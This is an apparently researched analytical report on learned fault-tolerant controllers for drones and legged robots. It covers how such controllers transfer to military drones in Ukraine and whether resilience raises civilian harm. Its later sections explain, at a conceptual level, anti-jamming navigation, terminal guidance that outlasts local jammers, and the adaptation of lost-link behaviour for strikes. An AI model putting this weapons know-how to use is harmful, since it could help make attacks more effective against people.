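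The drone's downward-facing sensors measure its distance from the ground and how fast the ground is moving past. They can stop giving valid readings when the drone is upside down or turning quickly, which is when a conventional state estimate tends to fail. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not use an explicit state estimate. They gave the controller flags that mark whether readings are valid and a *memory*, a set of numbers it carries forward and updates at every step. The controller can use past readings to infer quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as the drone's sideways speed. In simulation, the drone recovered in 95 percent of attempts with the memory and 87 percent without it.

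Another design choice made a much larger difference. During training, a second network called the *critic* predicts how much reward the controller will earn, and those predictions guide the adjustments to the controller. The team gave the critic the drone's true position and velocity from the simulator. When they gave it only the drone's sensor readings, success fell from 95 to 7 percent. The real drone flies without the critic, so it doesn't need this extra information in flight.

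In hardware tests, the drone recovered in 10 of 10 trials without disturbances, 8 of 10 in wind, and 8 of 10 with extra weight. It drifted further sideways than in simulation, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to the sensor that tracks the ground. That sensor works poorly over dim or featureless surfaces. The controller tolerates brief gaps in its data but still needs good readings afterward.

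A controller with memory can also identify a broken part that no sensor detects. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes a 68-kilogram four-legged robot whose controller infers from its recent movements that a joint has lost power. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, applied a similar idea to drones with weakened motors. In simulation, their controller succeeded in 95 percent of trials, compared with 86 percent for earlier adaptation methods.

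### Teachers and students

In *teacher–student training*, designers train a teacher controller in simulation with information that a real machine would not have, such as the exact shape of the ground. They then train a student to reproduce the teacher's actions or internal summary of the situation, using only the sensor data that the real machine would have. The student can recover only information that its sensors pick up. In *E2DRL* (2026), a four-legged robot had to pass under overhanging obstacles. The student, which used a depth camera, matched its teacher at clearances down to 28 centimetres but performed worse than the teacher between 27 and 24 centimetres.

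In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the method to help a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, cope with losing its only camera. Their teacher normally received a map of the terrain, but the team hid the map at random so that the teacher also had to learn to walk without it, using joint and rotation sensors. The student learned both ways of walking, as well as a *gate* that blocks visual information when the images appear unreliable.

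In simulations with heavily corrupted images, the full system crossed each of five kinds of terrain in 95 to 100 percent of trials. A version whose teacher always had the map never succeeded. A version with the masked teacher but no gate succeeded in 73 to 96 percent of trials, so most of the gain came from teaching the robot to walk without vision.

The team then covered the real robot's camera, dazzled it with a flashlight, waved a mirror in front of it and fed artificial noise and blur into its images. The robot kept walking on flat ground and stairs in almost every test. The exception was strong blur on stairs, where it succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 metres per second and two of five at 1 metre per second. The fallback restores only part of the robot's abilities. Wang and colleagues left gaps and high platforms out of the simulated corruption tests because a robot cannot prepare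 to jump without seeing what is ahead.

Switching to a fallback keeps a machine upright, but the machine may still not complete its task. *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) makes this point about drones that lose their camera images for several seconds. The drone can wait if the outage ends after a certain time, but it has to move if the outage depends on its position. At the start, the onboard data look the same in both cases. Extra cameras also help. In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026), a simulated drone lost one camera partway through each flight. It reached its goal in 74 percent of flights when it started with two cameras and in 92 percent when it started with four.

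### False data can be worse than none

A black image is recognisably abnormal, but a frozen image, in which the camera keeps sending the same old picture, looks normal. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the two failures in *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

One such model, π0.5, controlled a real robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in all ten trials with normal images, in nine when the camera overlooking the scene went black, and in only five when that camera froze. Any fault in the wrist camera reduced success to zero. In simulation, the robot's commands stayed almost normal for the first second after the wrist camera froze, then became unrelated to the correct ones as the picture went out of date. A frozen wrist camera was also more dangerous than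 a black one. With a second model, GR00T, at least one joint exceeded its speed limit in 82 percent of attempts when the camera froze and 3 percent when it was black.

Suh and colleagues then retrained π0.5 with a camera blacked out in 20 percent of the training samples. In simulation, this raised success with the scene camera blacked out from about 22 to 95 percent. The benefit carried over only partly to frozen images, where success rose from 3 to 53 percent for the scene camera and from 0 to 30 percent for the wrist camera. In one condition, the retrained robot exceeded its joint speed limits less often but bumped into other objects more often.

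A deliberate attack can be harder to detect than a frozen image. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan et al., 2025) trained a simulated drone to withstand false sensor data. During training, a teacher network received the identity of the attacked sensor and the size of the error. A student network then learned to reproduce the teacher's internal summary from the last 200 time steps of the drone's own data. This can work because false readings can contradict those from other sensors. For example, the reported position may drift sideways while the accelerometers register no matching movement. A residual test checks for the same contradiction explicitly.

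When the attacker supplied false satellite positions, a controller without this training crashed every time, while ARMOR reached its goal in 87 percent of flights and never crashed. A rival controller, trained against a simulated opponent, reached the goal in 82 percent. These figures need some caution because the team did not fly a real drone and counted a flight as a success if it ended within 5 metres of the goal, a loose standard when the false positions could be off by as little as 1 metre. Training also cannot help when two different true states produce exactly the same readings.

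### Faults outside the training range

Dash and colleagues also tested ARMOR on attacks that it had not met. They trained it on false data from one sensor and then attacked others:

| Sensor attacked in training | Sensors attacked in test | ARMOR's success | Rival's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Gyroscope | 60% | 0% |
| Satellite receiver | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 50% | 0% |
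| Gyroscope | Satellite receiver | 70% | 5% |
| Gyroscope | Satellite receiver and accelerometer | 55% | 5% |

ARMOR had succeeded in 83 to 87 percent of flights when the same single sensors were attacked after full training. Its performance declined in the unfamiliar cases, but it crashed in at most 10 percent of them. The rival did almost as well as ARMOR on familiar attacks but failed almost completely on new ones. A high score on the faults used in training is therefore weak evidence of how a controller will handle others.

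Faults that were absent from training are not always harmful. The gate in PROOF also rejected striped and mirror-like patterns that were not in its training data. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026), a legged robot coped with more missing depth measurements than its training had included, because enough of the terrain was still visible. But it struggled to climb high obstacles when the testers switched off its upper front camera, which removed a view it needed.

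The simulator can also omit an ordinary sensor limit. *RENet* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-legged robot that stops using its camera when an image differs too much from those in training. It walked about a kilometre outdoors, through dense grass and over stairs, without help. At the edges of high steps, however, it sometimes rejected good images, because the designers had not thought to simulate the real camera's inability to measure distances below about 10 centimetres. The mistake was harmless there because the robot could climb by feel.

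Adding more random noise does not reliably solve the problem. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes earlier work by Uesato and colleagues, who chose disturbances to make a learned controller fail and found failures that random disturbances would have been extremely unlikely to produce. A controller can therefore pass a very large number of random tests and still have a weakness that a determined opponent could find.

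### Why learned controllers are harder to inspect

An engineer can calculate before take-off which readings a Kalman filter will reject, using quantities that each have a name and a unit. ARMOR's controller instead acts on a list of 20 numbers that training produced. None of them has to correspond to position, speed or the size of an attack, and the code doesn't specify which readings the controller will discount. The network in Shikada and colleagues' robot has about 471 million adjustable values.

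Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast between rule-based and learned control in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of security in robots and vehicles. Older rule-based machines had limited autonomy, but engineers could validate them systematically because their structure was predictable. A learned controller may map sensor data directly to actions, and small errors can grow as each action changes what the sensors measure next. Testers then have to rely more on trying out situations, and they can't try them all. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI*, a policy paper mainly about civilian robots, that highly autonomous machines that keep learning also strain existing methods of safety testing.

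Designers can make these controllers easier to examine. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a learned racing drone whose internal estimates of position and velocity people can read and plot. Zhao and colleagues' network sets only the total thrust and rotation rate, and a conventional controller calculates the motor speeds. Both designs help engineers locate a problem, although they can't tell from a readable estimate how the network will use it. Wang and colleagues caution that the uncertainty score in PROOF, a warning signal, is not a calibrated probability that the camera is wrong.

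### What the papers say about military use

The six main experimental papers here, by Wang, Shikada, Suh, Zhao, Zhang, Dash and their colleagues, contain no impact statements and do not discuss military use. Zhao and colleagues mention infrastructure inspection and search-and-rescue as applications. Dash and colleagues list logistics, agriculture, surveillance and emergency services, and acknowledge Canada's Department of National Defence as one of their funders.

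Other reinforcement-learning papers differ in how they treat military use. The impact statement in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) warns that a malicious user could train agents for harmful ends, but it doesn't mention armed forces. *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (2024) names military applications as a potential negative impact and calls them a common concern in robotics research. Military use is the reason for Nodari and Cerutti's *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They argue that controllers must tolerate noise because incomplete information and hostile action are normal in military operations.

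## What carries over from a civilian controller to a weapon?

Armed forces already use software written for civilian drones, and most of the public evidence on how well it transfers comes from the war in Ukraine. Some functions transfer better than others. The software that keeps a parcel drone level needs almost no change to work in a weapon, but a parcel drone has no software for deciding whether to attack.

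| Function | What a civilian drone may already do | What a military user has to change or add |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | Hold a commanded height, speed and attitude | Little, apart from adjusting for weight and speed |
| Navigation without satellites | Hold position with a camera and motion sensors | Longer range, greater height, resistance to deliberate interference |
| Behaviour on lost link | Land, wait or fly home | The goal, from avoiding harm to continuing the mission |
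| Target recognition | Detect and follow people or vehicles | New training data, and retraining as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys |
| Engagement authority | Nothing equivalent | A way to decide what the weapon may attack, and when |

### Stabilisation and the strike on Russian air bases

Keeping a drone level is the same task whether it carries a weapon or a parcel, so the main adjustment is for weight. If a load adds half the drone's weight, the same change in thrust produces only two-thirds of the acceleration, so a controller tuned for the empty drone responds sluggishly. Parcel drones have this problem too, because they get lighter with each delivery.

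The best-known military use of a civilian stabiliser came on 1 June 2025, when the Security Service of Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, the service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near the bases. The drones ran ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot whose Kalman filter rejects bad sensor readings. Pilots outside Russia controlled them over a long-distance data link, so video and commands arrived late.

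The software and the pilots had different jobs:

- ArduPilot held each drone's attitude, heading and height while it waited for the next command.
- The pilots flew the drones to the parked aircraft by remote control.
- Image-recognition software may have helped with the final aim. CSIS considers this likely, because planners reportedly trained such software on retired Soviet aircraft in a museum, but finds no public confirmation that any drone carried out an autonomous strike.

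The same analysis is less cautious in its list of lessons, one of which credits AI-enabled targeting with "surgical precision". In this case, only the stabilisation is documented, and ArduPilot also provides that for hobbyists with a poor connection. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that the autopilot is nearly 20 years old and had been used earlier in the war.

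The autopilot was also a small part of the operation. Planning reportedly took more than 18 months, and CSIS attributes the success more to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics than to new technology. The scale of that success is uncertain, as Lawfare contrasts the Security Service's claim of hits on 41 aircraft with independent assessments.

### Navigation without satellites

Civilian drones lose satellite signals near tall buildings or indoors, usually briefly and over short distances. A military drone may have to fly through an hour of jamming. Even weapons designed for war have failed when jammed. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study based partly on interviews in Ukraine, reports that Russian jamming cut the accuracy of one guided artillery shell from 70 percent to 6 percent during Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

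The US drone maker Skydio's experience shows how much adaptation a drone can need. CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes it, drawing on interviews with the company. Skydio designed its older drone, the X2, to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when enemies rarely jammed radio links. The X2 used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming cut it off from its operators. Skydio staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine and used what they learned to develop its successor, the X10D, which can change frequency and navigate by camera.

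The X10D is mainly for commercial customers and public safety agencies, so in this case the drone built for the civilian market performed better in the war than the one built to a military specification. But its camera-based navigation initially worked only below 30 metres, because images from higher up contained too few distinct features. Skydio extended the limit to 300 metres, which made the drone far more useful for reconnaissance.

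Other developers started with the military problem. Shield AI, a US defence company, supplied a reconnaissance drone whose software combines data from cameras, motion sensors and any available satellite signals. It uses *factor graph optimisation*, which fits a series of recent positions to all the sensor data at once, whereas a standard Kalman filter updates only the latest position. In 2024 the drone passed a test against seven jammers. It then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found an air-defence battery, which Ukrainian rocket artillery struck. The drone has the same estimation problem as a civilian drone, but over much greater distances and with much more interference.

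Ukraine's long-range attack drones need to limit drift over hundreds of kilometres. An industry source told CSIS that some of them compare sensor readings with stored satellite and terrain data, as in the map matching described earlier. On one of the most successful models, the computer could fly parts of the route, but operators mostly controlled the final approach by hand.

### Behaviour on lost link

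When a civilian drone loses contact with its operator, it usually lands, hovers or flies home. Jamming is routine on a battlefield, and a drone that responded this way each time would rarely reach its target. Designers therefore keep much of the control software and change what it does when the link fails.

VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, has a mode that keeps the drone at the same height, speed and direction. The pilot can switch it on when jamming begins, let the drone cross the affected area and resume control on the other side. In engineering terms this is fail-operational, because the drone continues its task after a fault, though CSIS calls it a "fail-safe". Holding height and speed is an ordinary autopilot function. A parcel drone might use it to keep flying through a brief loss of signal, though its designers would then want it to land or return.

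### Recognising a target and completing the approach

Target recognition consists of detecting an object, classifying it and tracking it as it moves. Tracking transfers most readily. Skydio developed its tracking software in 2014 so that consumer drones could follow athletes, and later adapted it for military reconnaissance, which also requires the software to keep a moving object in view.

Classification needs new data, because a system trained on cyclists and cars has not learned to tell a tank from an inflatable decoy. A team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence built a large set of labelled military images. It kept a separate set, with camouflaged and partly hidden vehicles, to test whether the software could recognise examples it had not seen. The team found that small models trained for particular cameras and heights were more accurate than one general model. Developers have to keep retraining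 these models because the enemy changes its disguises.

The most common military use of tracking is to complete a drone's final approach. In the usual sequence, according to CSIS, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video feed and marks it. One algorithm then follows the target in the image while another steers the drone towards it. Kostiuk and colleagues write that the simplest systems only follow a patch of contrast and need no training, while more advanced ones recognise the type of object and can keep tracking it in cluttered surroundings.

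Even a few seconds of onboard guidance can defeat a local jammer. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. If the pilot marks the target from farther away, a drone moving at 20 metres per second has to guide itself for only the last 15 seconds. Onboard guidance also helps when nobody is jamming, because the pilot's video can lag. Pilots told CSIS of delays of two to three seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 kilometres per hour travels 28 to 42 metres.

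The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, relaying Reuters, describes a pilot with the call sign Mex who struck what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. He said he probably could not have done so without onboard guidance. His account shows that the method can work, but doesn't show how often it does.

Engagement authority has no equivalent in a civilian drone, and in these systems the pilot supplies it. VGI-9 requires a code before each mission, and the pilot must confirm the target before handing over control. After that, the drone can finish the attack if the link is lost, but the pilot can no longer correct it. Because a person chose the target, this sequence alone does not make the drone an autonomous weapon under the US definition.

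Reports from 2026 describe much the same division of work. Valle writes in the Norwegian news article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) that pilots still fly the drones manually, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reports in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that the technology cannot yet fully replace the operator. Some developers want more autonomy. CSIS describes a Ukrainian company that uses ArduPilot in its effort to build drones that could search an assigned zone and attack what they find there without a communications link. Such a drone would meet the US definition.

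### Where the 70–80 percent hit rate comes from

Advocates of onboard guidance often claim that it raises a drone's hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Those figures come from a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Her evidence is that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed the figures were correct. The study reports no trial or count of flights. A hit also may not destroy the target, because the drone may miss a tank's weak points.

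The 80 percent figure predates the study and began as a forecast. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units flying small attack drones hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 percent. The official predicted that AI could raise the hit rate to around 80 percent, according to a later Reuters article carried by The Christian Science Monitor. GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* attributes the forecast to Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian technology accelerator.

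By December 2024, DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI-Guided Drones Revolutionize Modern Warfare* (2024) was reporting as fact that AI-guided drones "consistently" exceeded 80 percent. Bondar's interviewees may have been speaking from experience or repeating a number already in circulation.

The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the starting rate. The lowest figures are for inexperienced pilots or typical missions with cheap drones, and the CSIS study itself gives 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled operators. In one of the few published counts, Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team for six months in late 2024 and early 2025, wrote in War on the Rocks that 43 percent of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The table shows how large an improvement a rate of 70 to 80 percent would be in each case.

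| Hit rate without onboard guidance | Basis | Improvement at 70–80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | Interviewees' estimate | 3.5 to 8 times |
| 30–50% | Official's estimate for most units | 1.4 to 2.7 times |
| 43% | One team's count | 1.6 to 1.9 times |

Bondar describes the improvement as three to four times, which fits her own figures only if the starting rate is near 20 percent. She also writes that guidance reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, a claim highlighted in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). This second claim may restate the first rather than add separate evidence. If each drone hits with probability *p*, the average number needed for one hit is 1/*p*, which gives 8.3 drones at a rate of 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent.

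A fair test would have the same crews attack similar targets with and without guidance, under similar jamming, and count every drone launched. Otherwise, units might skew the results by saving guided drones for their best pilots or easiest targets. The 2026 accounts include no such comparison. Kostiuk and colleagues report that even modest aiming software raised hit rates against moving vehicles and entrenched positions, but they give no number. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) argues that onboard guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay faced. Onboard guidance spread through short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range ones in 2026, though wide adoption is only indirect evidence of a high hit rate.

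The clearest 2026 measurement is for a different weapon, Russian guided bombs. Texty.org.ua's *Why Russian guided bombs are becoming more accurate* (2026) used satellite images to compare bomb craters in two frontline areas. In 2025, the bombs hit lines of trees, where soldiers often shelter, 1.3 times as often as they would have by chance. In 2026, the ratio was between almost 2 and 3.5. The analysis attributes the increase to new antennas that separate satellite signals from ground-based jamming, and Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports the same explanation.

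These ratios come from observed strikes, unlike the 70–80 percent figure, but they are not hit rates, and they could also have risen if Russian crews aimed at trees more often. They still suggest that resistance to jamming can matter a great deal in a weapon that has no onboard target recognition and was not developed from a civilian design.

Success rates can fall again when the enemy adapts. The FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, seems to have surprised Russian air defences when it appeared in late 2024. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reported in 2026 that the drone's effectiveness might be recovering after a "long and steep decline". The hit rate for any of these systems therefore depends on when it was measured as well as on the technology.

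### Controllers that relearn after damage

Military agencies also pay for this research directly. When DARPA (2021), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced its Learning Introspective Control (LINC) programme, it explained that crews who modify a vehicle or add equipment to it change its safe operating limits in ways the original designers could not have anticipated. John-Francis Mergen, the programme manager, argued that military systems will always need such changes and so need controllers that can adapt.

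Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Peraton Labs to help develop artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* describes the intended method, in which the controller builds a model from how the vehicle responds to commands. When the response changes sharply, the controller updates the model and works out a new way to control the vehicle. The controller in the Boeing 747 simulator similarly kept re-estimating the forces on the damaged aircraft. LINC's aim is broader because it covers events that nobody predicted at design time. DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control* lists ground vehicles, ships, drone swarms and robots as the platforms.

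The programme has progressed to trials on real machines. MIT and Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, tested an adaptive controller on 1.5-metre uncrewed boats and then on a 5-metre one, according to IEN's *Boeing Company's FALCON Program Helps Uncrewed Vehicles Adapt in Unpredictable Situations*. Other researchers tested phone-sized hardware on Army robots. These trials used boats and ground vehicles, so they don't show how well such a controller would handle battle damage to an aircraft.

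DARPA has promoted the same work in civilian and military terms. In *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024), DARPA introduced the Army robot tests by asking readers to imagine half as many vehicle accidents. A video published as Tech Briefs' *LINCing on the Charles River for AI-Enabled Safety Control Tests* uses the example of a truck with a burst tyre. DARPA's programme page instead mentions a strategic advantage over an adversary, and the trade press wrote of platforms damaged in battle. A research group's page on the project, also titled *Learning Introspective Control*, mentions physical attacks and unforeseen conditions in the same sentence, much as Bulusu classifies attacks and accidents together.

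### One problem statement for rescue and pursuit

Civilian and military problems can look alike even when the task is to follow someone. In *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a team of robots that must track moving targets while some robots lose their sensors or communications. A "target" here is the object to follow, which could be a lost hiker. The paper lists environmental monitoring, surveillance, and search and rescue as applications.

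The paper also describes the failures in military-sounding language. The robots fly through "danger zones" that can disable their sensors or jam their communications, and the causes include adversarial attacks. A robot loses contact with a teammate when

*d*(robot, jammer) ≤ *δ* × *d*(robot, teammate),

where *d* is distance and *δ* represents the strength of the jamming. If *δ* is 0.5 and the teammates are 100 metres apart, a robot within 50 metres of the jammer is cut off. Robots that can still communicate plan together, while an isolated robot plans for itself. The team chooses its movements to minimise

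*w*₁*E* + *w*₂*U* + *w*₃*S* + *w*₄*C*.

*E* is the error in tracking the targets, and *U* is the effort the robots use to move. *S* and *C* measure how far the plan violates the safety margins around the sensing and communication danger zones. The weights *w* set the importance of each term. In one experiment, three small drones followed three ground robots through two sensing danger zones and one communication danger zone.

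The formula is the same whether the team wants to rescue the target or attack it, so a military user could keep the mathematics and change what happens after the drones find someone. But the paper's simplifications matter more in a war. Its drones fly in open space without fixed obstacles, and its model treats unpredictable target movement as random noise. An enemy, unlike a hiker, may deliberately exploit the tracker's weaknesses.

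### How easy is the transfer?

The argument that civilian controllers transfer easily to weapons rests on speed and cost. Ukrainian forces turned racing drones into their most common strike weapon, and their engineers built recognition software from open-source computer vision models. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, and the changes needed to add final-approach guidance are "relatively simple".

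Fitting a controller to a particular drone still takes work. One Ukrainian supplier told CSIS that each new drone model needs manual adjustment and that integration takes several weeks to a month. Kostiuk and colleagues report that developers tune guidance units to specific airframes and that soldiers cannot swap the units in the field. A month of engineering is a small obstacle for a company or a government, but it prevents a soldier from moving a unit to any available drone.

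The environment can be a larger obstacle to reusing a controller than the airframe. Software that guides a drone through open air doesn't equip a ground robot to cross debris and craters that change from day to day. The changing terrain makes training data expensive to collect and quickly out of date. Kostiuk and colleagues found that most ground robots still relied on manual or semi-autonomous control.

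Some military buyers also want more than a cheap civilian design can offer. Small Wars Journal (2026) examines why the US Marine Corps chose two purpose-built strike systems that cost much more than ordinary quadcopters. It cites differences in technology, where Marines expect to fight, and the supply and maintenance they would need there. A drone that works well on a fixed front line near its own workshops may be a poor fit for a distant expedition.

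The figures on adoption support both sides. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI-assisted functions, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it produced that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described limited adaptations. Yet by July 2026 Axe reported that guided drones were striking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the contested zone. The delay was short by the standards of military procurement. Most of the work went into recognising disguised targets, resisting jamming and fitting the software to each drone. Stabilisation did not cause the delay, since ArduPilot had existed for years.

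## Does resistance to failure make a weapon more dangerous?

Many drone attacks fail today because the drone loses its signal, its position or its operator. The argument for worrying about resilient weapons starts from that fact and has three premises:

1. Jamming and lost links now stop many attacks.
2. Resilient control removes that check.
3. The controllers that do this spread cheaply.

If all three hold, more attacks will succeed, including wrongful ones. A *wrongful* attack here is one that hits people or things that the law of war protects, by mistake or on purpose. Deliberate attacks count because a better controller helps an operator hit a civilian bus as much as it helps one hit a tank.

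### How much does jamming stop?

Ukraine relies on electronic interference partly because interceptor missiles are scarce. Its Pokrova system sends drones false satellite signals (*spoofing*) over large areas, according to Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group. During a Russian attack on 5 September 2024, some drones reportedly turned back towards Russia and others flew to Belarus. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* reports an older estimate, by the Institute for the Study of War, of how many drones electronic warfare diverted over two months. Some of those may have been unarmed decoys, which Russia also launches in large numbers.

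Jamming still works against many short-range drones. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*, one regiment reports suppressing about 37 drones a day by electronic means alone. This figure is self-reported, and a success rate can't be calculated without a count of the drones that got through.

Jamming is only one of several ways to stop a drone. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarises a study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Ukrainian officers told RUSI that when they send 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended Russian site, about 10 usually arrive. Missiles and guns account for some of the losses, and they work just as well against a drone whose navigation is working. On the Ukrainian side, *Interceptor drones down one in three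 Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) quotes an air force commander who credits interceptor drones with about 30 percent of the Russian drones destroyed.

The first premise is therefore sound, but perfect resistance to jamming would not let every drone through. None of these sources separates the drones that jamming alone stopped from those another defence would have caught anyway.

### Other ways round jamming

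Fibre-optic drones provide the clearest evidence of what happens when jamming stops working. Each drone unrolls a thin glass fibre behind it that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. DroneXL (2026) reports that such drones, flown by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, killed at least ten Israeli soldiers and one civilian in southern Lebanon between April and early June 2026. A Russian fibre-optic drone reached the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv for the first time in February and hit a tree, according to Euromaidan Press' *Unjammable Russian fiber-optic drone reaches Kharkiv for first time*.

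These cases support part of the second premise, since attacks did get through once jamming no longer worked. But a cable protected these drones from jamming. They needed neither a fault-tolerant controller nor target-recognition software, because a pilot was watching throughout.

*The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) describes two other ways around jamming. Near Pokrovsk, Russian operators used drones on a frequency that Ukrainian jammers did not cover, and several villages fell before the defenders adapted. Elsewhere, a Russian unit called the Rubicon Centre attacks the jammers, and jamming weakens as the surviving equipment moves back from the front. Restricting resilient controllers would leave all of these methods available.

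A controller that needs no outside signal could still be harder to counter than a switch to a new frequency, because retuning a jammer would not affect it. Many weapons cannot yet operate without outside signals. After SpaceX blocked Russian users of its Starlink satellite service in February 2026, the Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already weakening Russia's long-range strikes on Ukrainian supply routes, although Russia was looking for substitutes.

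As for the third premise, cheap drones have clearly spread. DefStrat cites reports that Hezbollah builds its fibre-optic drones locally from commercial dual-use components. *Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones pose new challenge for Israel* (Ifrah and Chancellor, 2026) quotes an Israeli researcher who compares them to "children's toys". But this is evidence about airframes and cables, not controllers. For controllers, the premise is strongest for the sensor checks that ArduPilot and PX4 already provide for free. It is weaker for long-range navigation under jamming, which took companies and governments years to develop.

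### What has happened to civilians

Civilian casualties from short-range drones in Ukraine have risen sharply. The table combines UN figures from Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026), Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* and the UN monitoring mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

| Period | Killed by short-range drones | Injured |
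|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 218 | 1,511 |
| January–June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

July was the worst month of the war for these weapons. The mission suggests that a local ceasefire may partly explain lower casualties in the Kherson region in October.

The argument predicts this pattern, but resilient control may have contributed little to it. The figures do not separate drones with onboard guidance from those with cables or ordinary radio links, and they don't show how many drones each side launched. The drones' range has also grown, which put more towns within reach. *Deadly Drones* (2025), the mission's earlier bulletin, notes that short-range drones used to reach about 10 kilometres past the front line and could by then reach about 30.

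Most of the drones described in the bulletin were working as their operators intended. The monitors examined 3,030 civilian casualties and more than 100 videos from Russian drones, and concluded that better targeting had "not increased civilian protection". Pilots with live cameras followed ordinary cars and buses before attacking them, and drones hit ambulances and their crews at least 29 times. The monitors found that attacks in some areas were consistent with a policy of striking anything that moved.

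### A hypothetical hundred drones

Much depends on the error rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker launches 100 drones and jamming stops 80, so 20 arrive. If better control lets 70 arrive, there are 3.5 times as many strikes.

Wrongful strikes are the product of three quantities:

*W* = *N* × *a* × *e*,

where *N* is the number of drones launched, *a* the share that arrive and *e* the share of arriving drones that hit something they should not. If *e* stays at 10 percent, wrongful strikes also rise 3.5 times, from 2 to 7. The attacker has become no more careless, and the ratio of lawful to wrongful strikes is the same as before.

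| Case | Drones that arrive | Error rate | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Resilient control, same error rate | 70 | 10% | 7 |
| Resilient control, break-even | 70 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Resilient control, more accurate | 70 | 2% | 1.4 |
| Resilient control, less accurate | 70 | 20% | 14 |

To leave civilians no worse off, the error rate has to fall by the same factor that arrivals rise, from 10 percent to 10 × 20/70 = 2.9 percent. Halving it to 5 percent would still raise the number of wrongful strikes from 2 to 3.5.

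The example assumes that the attacker launches 100 drones either way. An attacker who wanted only 20 hits could get them with about 29 resilient drones, and wrongful strikes would stay at 2. Launching fewer drones seems the less likely response in a long war, since an army that can hit more targets usually has others it wants to strike.

Resilient drones could also reduce harm if they replaced a less accurate weapon. In October 2026, glide bombs killed 92 civilians in Ukraine, more than short-range drones did. But Kaushal and Cranny-Evans find that Russia has added drones and other precision weapons to its artillery without giving up massed fire, so resilient drones may not replace less accurate weapons.

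### The case for a weapon that stays under control

A weapon that goes out of control still carries its explosive, and it comes down wherever the fault leaves it. The first fibre-optic drone confirmed in Lebanon's border war landed in the garden of a home in the Israeli town of Kiryat Shmona, according to Al Majalla's *How fibre-optic drones are reshaping warfare*. *Deadly Drones* documents two cases in May 2025 in which drone remnants exploded as residents inspected or tried to remove them, killing one man and injuring a father and daughter. The drones that Ukraine's spoofing sent towards Belarus were also armed, or possibly armed, as they flew over people who had nothing to do with the attack.

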